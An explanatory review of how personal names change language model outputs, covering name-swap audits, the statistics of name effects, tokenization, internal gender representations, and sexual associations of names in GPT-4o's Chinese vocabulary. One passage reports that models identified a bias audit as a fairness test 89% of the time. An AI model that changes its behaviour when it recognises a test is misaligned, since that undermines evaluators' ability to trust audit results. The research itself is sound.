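# How personal names change language model outputs, and whether the effects hold across languages

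## Names as signals and how swapping them measures bias

A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by estimating which words are likely to follow the text it has received. Changing a person's name in that text can change the answer, even when the name is irrelevant to the question. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and several other models for advice involving a named person, for example when negotiating to buy a car. The advice was systematically less favorable for names common among racial minorities and women, and least favorable for names associated with Black women. This pattern held across 42 prompt templates. Including a relevant number in the prompt counteracted the disparity, while adding descriptive detail had mixed effects and sometimes widened it.

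In statistical terms, a name is a conditioning variable, meaning a part of the input that changes the probabilities of the model's outputs. Every word of a prompt can be one. Users add phrases like "in euros" or "keep it short" to change the answer, but a name is usually there for another reason, such as the convention of putting one at the top of a résumé. Because the answer doesn't show the name's influence, the name is a hidden conditioning variable. A car buyer who receives a suggested offer would have to ask again under another name to learn that the figure depended on it. Similarly, a person who asks ChatGPT for "ECE projects" cannot see that their name influenced whether it read the abbreviation as early childhood education or as electrical and computer engineering.

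### The name-substitution audit

Researchers' standard test for the influence of a name is a name-substitution audit. They send the model the same input many times, changing only the name, and compare the outputs. The design comes from labour economics, and most researchers who audit language models trace it to a field experiment that Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* Between July 2001 and May 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They sent most advertisers two higher-quality and two lower-quality résumés. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a white-sounding name and the other an African-American-sounding name.

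Bertrand and Mullainathan took the names for their résumé experiment from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979, looking for first names far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped the names that people didn't reliably associate with the expected race. Maurice and Jerome, for instance, were much more common among African-Americans, but many people did not perceive them as African-American names.

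Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points means white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, about the same increase as eight additional years of work experience would have brought. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

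Language models allow a tighter comparison than the field experiment, because a researcher can give a model the same document under every name on a list. No employer in the field experiment judged one résumé under two names, so the gap could be measured only as an average over many employers. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) combined 12 applicant profiles with 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, to produce 480 documents each for hiring, lending and medical triage.

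Name-swapping loses one advantage when it is applied to models. Bertrand and Mullainathan preferred paper applications to the older method of sending actors to interviews partly because the actors knew the purpose of the study and could change their behaviour to suit it. Models can often identify the purpose too. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applicants with identical profiles, then showed them the request and asked what it had been for. The models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked all such applicants equal, though not necessarily to hide a bias, since they did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood.

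### Defining and estimating the name effect

For two names *n* and *n′*, the name effect is

E[Y | x, n] − E[Y | x, n′]

Here *x* is the rest of the input, which is identical in both terms. *Y* is the output expressed as a number, such as a rating, a salary in dollars, or 1 for "invite" and 0 for "reject". The vertical bar means "given". *E* is the expected value, the average over many runs, which is used because models usually pick their words partly at random and so can answer the same prompt differently each time. To compare two groups of names, the researcher averages each term over the names in its group, and usually also over many documents *x*.

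Suppose a researcher asks a model to score a résumé from 0 to 100 and repeats the test 1,000 times under each of eight names. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Average score | Name 1 | Name 2 | Name 3 | Name 4 | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 74 | 70 | 71 | 69 | 71 |
| Group B | 73 | 68 | 66 | 69 | 69 |

The name effect between the groups is 2 points. A researcher who had tested only A's name 1 against B's name 3 would have reported 8 points, while testing only A's name 4 against B's name 1 would have given 4 points in the opposite direction. More runs would not remove this discrepancy, because it comes from differences between the names themselves. If a name's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a thousand runs are already enough to estimate its average to within about 0.3 points.

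With *k* names per group and *m* runs per name, the squared standard error of the group gap is roughly

(s_A² + s_B²)/k + 2σ²/(km)

where *s_A* and *s_B* are the standard deviations of the name averages within each group and *σ* is the standard deviation of single runs. In the example the first term comes to about 3.3 and the second to about 0.01. The standard error is therefore about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the gap. Additional runs shrink only the second term, which is negligible already. An analyst who treated the 8,000 runs as 8,000 independent observations would arrive at a standard error of about 0.12 and announce an overwhelming result. Forty names per group with the same spread would bring the true figure down to about 0.6, and then a gap of 2 points would stand out.

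For any claim about groups of names, the name is the unit of sampling, and the number of model calls is a poor measure of how reliable the result is. (For a claim about two particular names, the calls are the right thing to count.) In the 2004 experiment, callback rates ranged from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony among African-American women's names, and from 7.9% for Emily to 13.1% for Kristen and Carrie among white women's names. A study that used only Emily and Ebony would have found an advantage for the African-American name. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that, with about 200 résumés per female name, chance alone could produce much of the spread between names. Vohra and Ravikiran give each name its own random deviation in the statistical model, so that variation between names widens the error bars. They still list the use of five names per group as a limitation.

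Longer lists of names help, up to a point. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) took 200 names from each of three published sources, with very little overlap, and inserted them as a remembered user name before requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They compared the answers with those to the same requests without a name. The resulting shifts correlated at about 0.99 across the three lists, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the shifts for Black and white names also correlated at about 0.99. Most of the agreement between lists must therefore come from having any name at all, so it is poor evidence that the lists would agree on the much smaller gap between groups. Abdullah X (2026) found a similar effect with Chilean surnames in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*.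 One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, scored applicants lower whenever a surname was visible, whichever kind it was. Comparing named with nameless inputs measures the effect of having a name as well as any difference between groups.

Audits report gaps on many scales. To make them comparable, researchers calculate an effect size by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the outcome. Vohra and Ravikiran found that Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, an effect size of 0.04. None of their 36 planned comparisons on five current models, including this one, was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. A non-significant result can mean that the effect is tiny or that there is too little data, so Abdullah X decided in advance to treat any effect within 0.10 standard deviations of zero as practically nil and tested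 whether each model's result fell within that range.

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Because it uses only positions, a single extreme value cannot dominate it. Bertrand and Mullainathan used a rank correlation to test an objection to their experiment.

### What else a name signals

Employers may have reacted to the class a name suggests rather than to race. To check, the economists ranked the first names within each race and gender group by callback rate and by the share of babies with that name whose mothers had finished high school. If employers were penalising a poor background, names with more educated mothers should have received more callbacks. Instead, the correlation was negative in all four groups, ranging from −0.03 to −0.60. Each correlation was based on only eight or nine names and none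 was statistically significant, so the test is evidence against the class explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Evidence from birth records makes the worry harder to dismiss. Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, analysed more than sixteen million births in California between 1961 and 2000 and scored each name on an index:

BNI = 100 × Pr(name | Black) / [Pr(name | Black) + Pr(name | white)]

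A name that Black parents choose four times as often as white parents scores 80 on the index. In the early 1960s, a name's score was only weakly related to the family's circumstances. Black and white parents' naming patterns diverged sharply in the early 1970s, and by the end of the century a distinctively Black name had become a strong signal of socio-economic status. Among Black women of the same age, education and postal district, Fryer and Levitt found that those with a name no white parents used were 10 percentage points more likely to have been born to a teenage mother than those with a name equally common among Black and white parents.

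People seem to pick this up when they read names. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with various first names. In the New York birth records, about 92% of DaQuans and about 92% of Jabaris have Black mothers, but 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris' mothers. Across all the Black names in the survey, respondents recognised those from the least educated quarter of mothers as Black 91.8% of the time, and those from the most educated quarter only 59.5%. Names that signal race clearly therefore tend to signal low class too, while an audit that used a list of Jabaris and Nias would have a weaker racial signal. Gaddis measured human perception, and a model's may differ; Vohra and Ravikiran note that they did not check how strongly their models registered each name.

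Names can signal more than race and class. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from the study of naming: South Indian names often indicate caste, Andrea is typically a boy in Italy and a girl in Germany, and Kevin has lower-class associations in Germany. Names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. Rare names may have an effect because they are rare, which is why Abdullah X compared elite Chilean surnames with both common surnames and rare ones that had no elite association. Some names point to one individual. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) replaced the names of fictional characters in a set of reading questions, leaving plot and dialogue intact, and four of the five models tested lost between 3.54 and 9.74 points of accuracy on average. That drop comes from the loss of familiar characters and has little to do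 with how a model treats an ordinary applicant.

Gautam and colleagues conclude that names are a poor stand-in for a person's race or gender. Software that guesses these attributes from names has overall error rates from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English* (Gautam, 2026) makes the same criticism of fairness research that assumes a one-to-one match between names and groups.

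An audit does not have to assume that a name matches its bearer's group. The researcher changes only the name, so the difference in output is an effect of the name, whichever of its associations is responsible. Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote that, strictly speaking, their effects concern "the racial soundingness of names". An applicant called Lakisha loses the callback whether the reader inferred her race or her parents' income. But the design does not support extending the result from the name to the whole group. Gaddis reports that in New York between 1994 and 2012, only 18.9% of Black children received a distinctively Black name, and an audit of such names does not measure what happens to the rest. Gautam and colleagues accept research into what models associate with names, call experiments on imaginary people marginally acceptable, and reject conclusions about real people based on their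 names alone.

Whether a name affects its bearer's life is a separate dispute. Fryer and Levitt followed Black women born in California in 1973 and 1974 and, after controlling for background, found no compelling evidence that a distinctively Black name harmed their later lives. They reconcile this with the résumé experiments by noting that interviewers see an applicant's race anyway, that some employers do not discriminate, and that few people find work through advertisements. These arguments describe a labour market in which many people read applications independently, and they would carry less weight if many employers screened applications with the same few models.

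Researchers can also partly separate the signals a name carries. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-room triage, swaps Keisha for Aaliyah, both Black women's names, to show how much the output changes when race and gender stay the same. Another swap keeps the name and changes only the stated gender, from "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male".

### Names and explicit labels

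The word "male" in that last swap is an explicit label, meaning that it states group membership directly. Many studies of bias use labels instead of names, so a prompt might mention "a Hispanic woman" rather than "Ms. Hernandez", as it would in an audit. A label makes clear which group the researcher means and carries less incidental information about class or age than a name does. But labels are rarer in ordinary use, since few people state their race when they ask about a salary.

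Names and explicit group labels may affect models differently, but the evidence is mixed on how. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that labels may trigger stereotypes more readily, because a model would have encountered generalisations about groups in text that discusses them as groups. But Vohra and Ravikiran cite earlier work in which models responded more kindly to a group stated outright than to the same group signalled indirectly. Some experiments now include both. The hiring study *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) runs one test with the 25 most popular male and female names and another with gender-neutral names followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)".

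Tonneau and colleagues made the largest direct comparison of names with other signals of race, sending 14.8 million prompts to three models. In one condition, the model's stored notes gave the user's name as Tyrone, and in another they described the user as a Black male. For the same racial group, the shifts produced by names and by explicit labels correlated at about 0.84, well below the 0.99 between lists of names. Average outcomes for Black and white users were close to equal with names, but labels and dialect often produced a gap. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the gap depended on how race was signalled, with some signals favouring Black users and others favouring white users.

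## How a model learns associations for a name

A language model learns its associations from text. During pre-training, its first and longest stage of training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it slightly better at predicting the next word in a very large body of text. If certain words tend to follow Latisha or Donald, using the name improves the model's predictions, so the adjustments lead the model to use it. The model learns these associations even though nobody has labelled either name with a race, a gender or a political party.

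### From the name to the next word

Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are the words, parts of words or single characters in the model's vocabulary. Frequent strings tend to have their own token, while the tokenizer splits rarer ones into several. For example, a tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee" (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026, *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*).

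Every token has a vector, a list of numbers that the model learns during pre-training. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vector for Emily reflects the words that appeared around that name. Emilee is split into two tokens, so the model starts from two vectors, which also reflect every other word containing those tokens.

The vectors then pass through a few dozen layers, which mix in information from the rest of the prompt. In "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?", the second Jody's vector would be different if Jody were a comedian. Layers also contain thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which it adds to the vector passing through the layer in proportion to how strongly the input activates it. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, worked out which words these additions favour in the last layers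 of three open models. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B favours Li, Huang, Wang and other Chinese surnames. However, most of their material mentioned a group, a country or a language rather than a personal name. When they reversed the output of neurons linked to race or ethnicity, some biased predictions changed but much of the bias remained, which suggests that these associations are spread across many units.

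In the last step, the model converts its final vector *h* into a probability for every token *w*:

P(w) = exp(h · u_w) / Σ_v exp(h · u_v)

Here *u_w* is the output vector for *w*, the dot product *h · u_w* is the token's score, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A different name changes *h* and therefore the scores. If swapping the name raises the score of "yes" by 0.5 relative to "no", the odds of "yes" against "no" grow by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.65, whatever they were before. If the two answers were equally likely, the probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 62%, but if it was already 99%, it rises only to 99.4%. The same shift can therefore decide the answer to an ambiguous request but make almost no difference when the rest of the prompt settles the answer.

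### Words that occur near a name

The words that appear near names are enough to sort the names by social group. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) showed this in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* using word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a single vector regardless of context. They used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the vectors of common US first names into 12 groups, without any information about who bears the names. In an embedding trained on about 100 billion words of Google News, the groups followed gender, age and ethnicity. The group that included Janice and Jeanette was 98% female, with an average birth year of 1968, while the average for Kayla's group was 1993. The group that included Miguel and Violeta was 70% Hispanic. Another consisted of evidently Israeli names, which a researcher in the United States might not have thought to test.

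Swinger and colleagues then looked for the words that went with each group. They sorted 30,000 frequent words into 64 topics, such as food or occupations, and scored words within a topic by

(X − μ) · (A − T)

where *X* is the average vector of the name group, *μ* the average over all the groups, *A* the average of the chosen words and *T* the average of the topic. The score is high when the names differ from other names in the same direction as the words differ from the rest of their topic. Among occupations, Janice's group matched "registered nurse" and "homemaker", Miguel's matched "translator" and "smuggler", and the group around Dashaun and Jamell matched "cab driver" and "jailer". Dashaun's group also matched "aggravated robbery".

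With so many names and words, some matches would arise by chance. The researchers therefore rotated the word vectors at random 10,000 times, leaving the name vectors in place, and compared the real scores with the rotated ones. In the Google News embedding, 235 associations passed this test. The researchers also asked American crowd workers which name group society would stereotypically connect with a set of words. The workers had about eight options on average, and their most common choice matched the algorithm's 65% of the time across the strongest results from three embeddings.

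Some of these associations are stereotypes, and others are closer to cultural description, such as "kosher" for the Israeli names. Co-occurrence doesn't separate the two, and it reflects what people write about, which in a news corpus includes a lot of crime. The associations also extend beyond names. In the same embedding, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". A college sport on a résumé could therefore carry some of the same information even without the name.

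Language models now use word vectors that change from sentence to sentence instead of fixed ones, but they can still sort names by group. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, found that models could infer the self-reported race of voters in Florida and North Carolina from their names with up to 84.7% accuracy.

### Famous bearers

A model can also associate a first name with one particular person. Newspapers write about a few Donalds far more than about all the others, and a corpus of web text has the same imbalance. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave several models a text ending in a first name and recorded the most likely next word. The largest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, gave "Trump" a 99% probability after "A new report from CNN says that Donald". The probability was still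 34% when the text introduced Donald as the writer's best friend.

The person a model associates with a first name depends on the context and the training data. After "Marco", the same model favoured "Rubio" in the news prompt (98%) and "Polo" in a prompt about a newly published biography (68%). In the news prompt, the largest GPT-2 gave the right surname for 62% of a list of people prominent in the US media, while the original GPT, which was trained on fiction, did so for 7%.

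First names can also affect what a model writes. Shwartz and colleagues had each model continue "Donald is a" 50 times, did the same for other names, and deleted the name from the results. They then trained simple classifiers to tell which of two names a continuation had followed. For the largest GPT-2, the classifiers' score for Donald was 0.92, where 1 is perfect, against an average of 0.55 over all names. They also did well on Virginia and Irma, probably because one is a state and the other was a widely reported hurricane. Continuations for Donald were also more negative than average, with a negativity score of 0.55 against 0.33. Alice scored even higher, at 0.62, so a controversial bearer cannot be the only cause of negative text.

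In a further test, models answered reading-comprehension questions about two people, and the researchers swapped the two names. Among models trained on a standard question-answering dataset, the swap changed between 7% and 16% of answers. In one of these models, RoBERTa-large, swapping the name Hillary changed 35%. Models trained instead on Winogrande, a dataset full of names that refer to nobody in particular, changed at most 2.5% of their answers. Later training can apparently suppress an association that pre-training created. These models and the exact percentages are now obsolete, but a name's familiar bearers still affect newer models. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* found that renaming fictional characters lowered the accuracy of 2026 models.

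### Rare names and split names

Names also differ in how often they appear in a model's training data. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) counted how often 3,757 US first names appeared in reconstructions of the training corpora for four early models. They labelled each name with the race and gender of most of its bearers. The results for BERT, a Google model trained partly on Wikipedia, were as follows.

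| Names most common among | Median occurrences in Wikipedia | Share that are single tokens in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 62% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 33% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 33% |
| White women | 5,968 | 31% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 22% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8% |

The groups are in the same order in both columns. Across individual names, the rank correlation between a name's frequency and whether it was a single token was 0.84 for BERT and at least 0.63 for the other three models.

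Wolfe and Caliskan also tested how much context changes a name's vector. They collected 1,000 Reddit sentences containing Taylor, replaced it with each of the other names, and calculated how similar each name's vectors were across the sentences. Context changed the vectors of rare names less than those of common ones, with rank correlations between frequency and similarity from −0.52 to −0.76.

They concluded that the models had overfitted rare names, so that the names' vectors stayed too close to the few contexts in which they had occurred. Their main evidence was that rare names moved further from their starting vectors as they passed through the layers. But Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in the code for that calculation. After correction, there was no significant relationship between a name's frequency and how far its vector moved. The correction doesn't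 affect the results on token counts and on similarity across sentences, but it removes most of the support for the overfitting explanation.

The reported link between a name's rarity and prejudice is also fragile. In BERT, rarer names from minority groups were closer to unpleasant words when the test used 25 words per category, with a rank correlation of 0.49 between name frequency and pleasantness. With eight words per category, the correlation was −0.02. In the other three models, it was weak with both lists.

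Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, looked for consequences in a model's answers. They used Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as what someone will want to do after a doctor has told them to rest. A name should not affect the answer. The researchers inserted the 200 most common and the 200 least common names from 139 years of US records into each question. Because a name usually determines the pronouns that follow it, they separated its direct effect from the indirect effect of changing "he" to "she". Besides accuracy, they measured agreement:

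A = Σ_j n_j(n_j − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

*N* is the number of names and *n_j* is the number of names for which the model chose answer *j*, so *A* is the probability that two names picked at random get the same answer.

Before any training on the task, BERT was less accurate with rare names than with common ones. After training, none of the three models, BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, showed a significant difference in accuracy, but agreement, a measure of how consistent their answers were, remained 1% to 2% lower for rare names. Gender had no significant direct effect. GPT-2 split names such as Andrine and Windfield into several tokens, and these names activated different groups of neurons from Mary and James. Jeoung and colleagues don't claim that this caused the inconsistency. Their rare names also include Leuven and Navajo, which in most text refer to a city and a people, so some of the effect could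 come from these other meanings.

### Separating rarity from ethnicity

Black and Hispanic women's names are rarer in text and more often split into several tokens, so an audit that compares Latisha with Emily varies race, frequency and tokenization together. Researchers can separate these properties by comparing names that share one and differ in another, as An and Rudinger (2023) did with 686 names in *Nichelle and Nancy*.

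An and Rudinger also used Social IQa, but they inserted particular words into the wrong answers and counted how often BERT chose a wrong answer containing each word. With Nichelle in the question, for example, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. Rates like this for hundreds of words formed a profile of each name, and the researchers tested whether they could predict a name's group from its profile. If BERT treated two groups alike, the predictions would be correct about half the time.

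Researchers could perfectly distinguish Black women's names from white women's names even when every name was a single token, so splitting names into multiple tokens cannot explain the whole difference. When they held race and gender fixed, they could usually distinguish single-token names from split ones too. The results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa were similar but weaker. GPT-2's tokenizer divides names differently. For example, it splits Nancy into "N" and "ancy".

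This design shows that a model treats two groups of names differently, but not that it treats either group worse. It also does not fully separate the effects of rarity and token length, since names split into several tokens are usually rarer. An and Rudinger did find some evidence of where the differences originate. They rewrote BERT's training questions so that every group of names appeared about equally often, which made the set 16 times larger. The trained model still treated the groups differently, and they concluded that most of the effect came from pre-training.

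Nayeem and Rafiei extended the comparison to current tokenizers, using 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register and 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12. Among 7,469 more common names with clear demographic associations, 64.8% of white men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of Black women's names. The gap remained after a regression controlled for each name's length and its frequency in the register. Compared with white names, the odds of being a single token were 0.42 times as high for Black names, 0.47 times as high for Hispanic names and 1.55 times as high for Asian names. However, a name can be common among voters but rare in the text used to build a tokenizer, so differences in how often names appear in that text may explain part of the remaining gap.

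To find out whether token length matters when ethnicity stays the same, Nayeem and Rafiei formed 200 pairs of names. Both names in a pair belonged to the same racial and gender group and were similar in frequency, length and strength of association with the group, but one was a single token and the other took two or three. The researchers placed them in prompts about a fellowship, a job, a medical assessment and a loan. They then read off, at a middle layer, the probabilities the model would give to a list of adjectives, and combined them into a score:

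S(name) = Σ_a P(a | name) × w_a

The weight *w_a* measures how strongly adjective *a* fits the judgement being made. For a fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of +5.00, "promising" +0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For a medical assessment, where a positive weight indicates concern, "worried" has a weight of +4.06 and "healthy" −2.88.

On average, single-token names scored higher in all four settings, by 0.13 for the fellowship and 0.05 to 0.07 for the others. The outputs contained more praise for these names as fellowship applicants and more worry about them as patients, so the pattern isn't simply favouritism. Most of the average difference came from Qwen3-4B, where the gaps were between 0.15 and 0.37. In Llama-3.1-8B they were at most 0.03, and in the third model, Ministral-3-3B, the gap for loans was reversed.

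By the final layer, the gap had shrunk for the fellowship and reversed for the job and the medical assessment. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could also shrink the gap or change its direction without changing the tokenizer. Among otherwise similar names, token length therefore makes a difference inside a model, but that difference is a poor guide to what a user will see. Nayeem and Rafiei don't present token length as the cause of name effects, since nobody outside the developers knows how often each name occurred in pre-training.

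### Gender inside the model and in its answers

The same gap between internal traces and visible behaviour appears with gender. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, studied 470 first names in four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. To find a direction in the vector space that corresponds to gender, they took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", averaged each word's vector over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts, and found the direction along which the pairs differed most. They then used the position of a name's vector along this direction to measure how feminine the name is to the model.

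This measure correlated with the share of women among a name's bearers in US records, at 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 in Mistral-7B. When the researchers directly asked the models whether a person with that name was male or female, the probability of "female" correlated more strongly with the records, at 0.87 and 0.91 respectively. Mentioning an occupation shifted both measures, with "nurse" making a name more feminine and "comedian" making it more masculine, especially for names that men and women share.

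An and colleagues then tested whether the internal measure predicts biased answers. They gave the models 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, with pronouns removed, and asked them to identify the person's occupation. Every biography appeared under all 470 names, for a total of about 3.6 million prompts per model. In one case, Llama identified a writer of sports-themed religious devotions as a pastor when the name was Luis or Logan, and as a journalist when it was Alejandra or Khadijah.

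For each occupation, they calculated how strongly a name's femininity correlated with the share of correct answers, and how strongly its internal gender measure correlated with the probability of the right occupation. These are some of the results for Llama:

| Occupation | Femininity and correct answers | Internal measure and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
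| Journalist | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Accountant | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Physician | −0.14 | −0.34 |
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Over all 28 occupations, the two columns are moderately correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. An auditor who relied on the internal measure would still have missed most of the bias for nurses and journalists, and would have raised a false alarm about accountants and physicians. The false alarms may arise partly because a name can lower the probability of "accountant" while leaving it the most likely answer. The misses are harder to explain, but a single line for gender leaves out anything else a name contributes, and later layers can change what an earlier one contained.

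### Choosing between two names

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of several properties of names in one experiment, using only the models' answers. They wrote 30 sentences with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked models which of two first names fitted better. The names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half the pairs differed in decade and half in gender, and the two names appeared in random order. The abstract mentions six models, but the tables list five, which account for all 300,000 answers. The tables are also inconsistent about which versions of Llama and Gemma were tested.

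A regression estimated the influence of each property while holding the others fixed. The numbers below are changes in log-odds, the same scale as the scores in the formula for next-word probabilities. A change of 0.69 doubles the odds of a choice, and a negative number means the opposite preference.

| Model | Listed first | Female | Older | More popular | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.09 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
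| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.36 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Llama | 0.91 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 | 1.56 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The order of the options had the largest effect. In Phi-3.5-mini, being listed first multiplied a name's odds of being chosen by about 22. Gender came next in four of the five models, generally followed by age and popularity, with race usually last. This ranking is rough because the size of each effect depends on the units the researchers used to measure the property. The evidence for a general racial preference in this task is weak, since they report no standard errors and the preference for white names reverses in two models.

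The preferences varied widely with the sentence. Mistral favoured women's names more than usual for someone who "recently got in a fight with a spouse", and older names more than usual for a director managing ten teams. Bhetwal and colleagues interpret this as the sentence amplifying an existing bias. But their average depends on which 30 sentences they chose, and many of those describe adults. Someone who has just turned 45 is far more likely to have a name popular in the 1980s than one popular in the 2010s, so part of the preference for older names is a sensible guess.

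Bhetwal and colleagues saw no sign that the number of tokens influenced the choice, and left it out of the regression. This conflicts less with the earlier studies than it seems to, because all the names they tested were among the 500 most popular of their decade and gender, whereas Jeoung and colleagues compared the most common names with the rarest. Among popular names, differences in token length and exposure are probably too small to have a noticeable effect beside those of gender, age and the order of the options.

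## Sexual associations of names in training data and outputs

Some of the web text that gives names their associations is pornographic, and the amount varies by language. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) cites an audit of CCAligned, a collection of translated web pages in 119 languages. More than 10% of the material was pornographic in 11 of the languages, and the share reached 24% for English paired with Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya.

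A person's name is also a different string in each script. If someone appears in Chinese mostly on adult sites and in English mostly in film listings, a model learns one set of neighbouring words for the Chinese characters and another for the Latin letters. One way to express the strength of a sexual association in a given language is the ratio

L = P(sexual | name, language) / P(sexual | language)

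*L* is the share of pages containing the name that are sexual, divided by the share of all pages in that language that are sexual. In an invented example, 300 of the 1,000 Chinese pages that mention a woman are pornographic. If 10% of all Chinese pages are pornographic, *L* is 3 and her name has a clear sexual association. If 30% are, *L* is 1, and pages with her name are no more likely to be pornographic than Chinese pages in general.

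### A performer's name in OpenAI's vocabulary

In May 2024, MIT Technology Review reported that many of the longest Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o came from pornography and gambling sites. The longest one was an advertisement for free Japanese pornographic videos. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the vocabulary systematically in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. Token 185,946 is the Chinese form of a Japanese adult-film performer's name, which the researchers partly mask in print. GPT-5 still had the same vocabulary in August 2025.

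A name becomes a token through byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, counts every pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. The performer's name has five characters, and shorter pieces of two, three and four characters are tokens too. Tokenizers usually split text at spaces before merging. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole phrase can become one token, while an English phrase stays in several pieces.

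Zhang, Wang and colleagues class the token as adult content, not as a name, based on where it appears on the web. With Google's filter off, three of the first five search results for it were pornographic sites. For Donald Trump's Chinese name, which is also a single token, all five were news sites.

The same panel of experts labelled 219 tokens as adult content, or 13.2% of the Chinese tokens with more than two characters, and another 27.7% as gambling. The two categories total about 41%, but the abstract of Zhang, Wang and colleagues' conference version gives 23%, even though its table is identical. None of the other vocabularies they examined had more than eight adult tokens, and some of those are ordinary terms such as "sexual disease".

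Because the algorithm merges frequent pairs first, a low token number indicates a frequent string. To turn numbers into frequencies, the researchers trained tokenizers on public corpora, where they could count the tokens, and fitted a curve:

F(i) = e^a × i^b

*F* is the frequency of token number *i*, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants, with *b* negative. They then estimated a token's share of all Chinese text by weighting its frequency by its length in bytes, *S*:

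R(t) = F(t) × S(t) / Σ_c F(c) × S(c)

The sum runs over all Chinese tokens. For the performer's name, the result was 0.000085%. By the paper's figures, her name makes up about 0.017% of the text on web pages that mention her. Dividing the first number by the second suggests that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data.

To check the estimate, Zhang, Wang and colleagues added such pages to the Pile, a public training corpus, at a rate of 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer on the result. Her name became token 181,497, close to its number in OpenAI's vocabulary, and other rates gave a worse match. But the Pile is mostly English, and the estimate was for a share of Chinese text, so the check doesn't test quite the same quantity.

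They also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese "hello". By their formulas, most of this factor comes from the name's length. The name is token 185,946 and the greeting is token 188,633, so their curve gives the two almost the same frequency. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, which accounts for a factor of 2.5. The name therefore probably takes up about 2.6 times as much text as the greeting but occurs about equally often, which is still remarkable for one performer.

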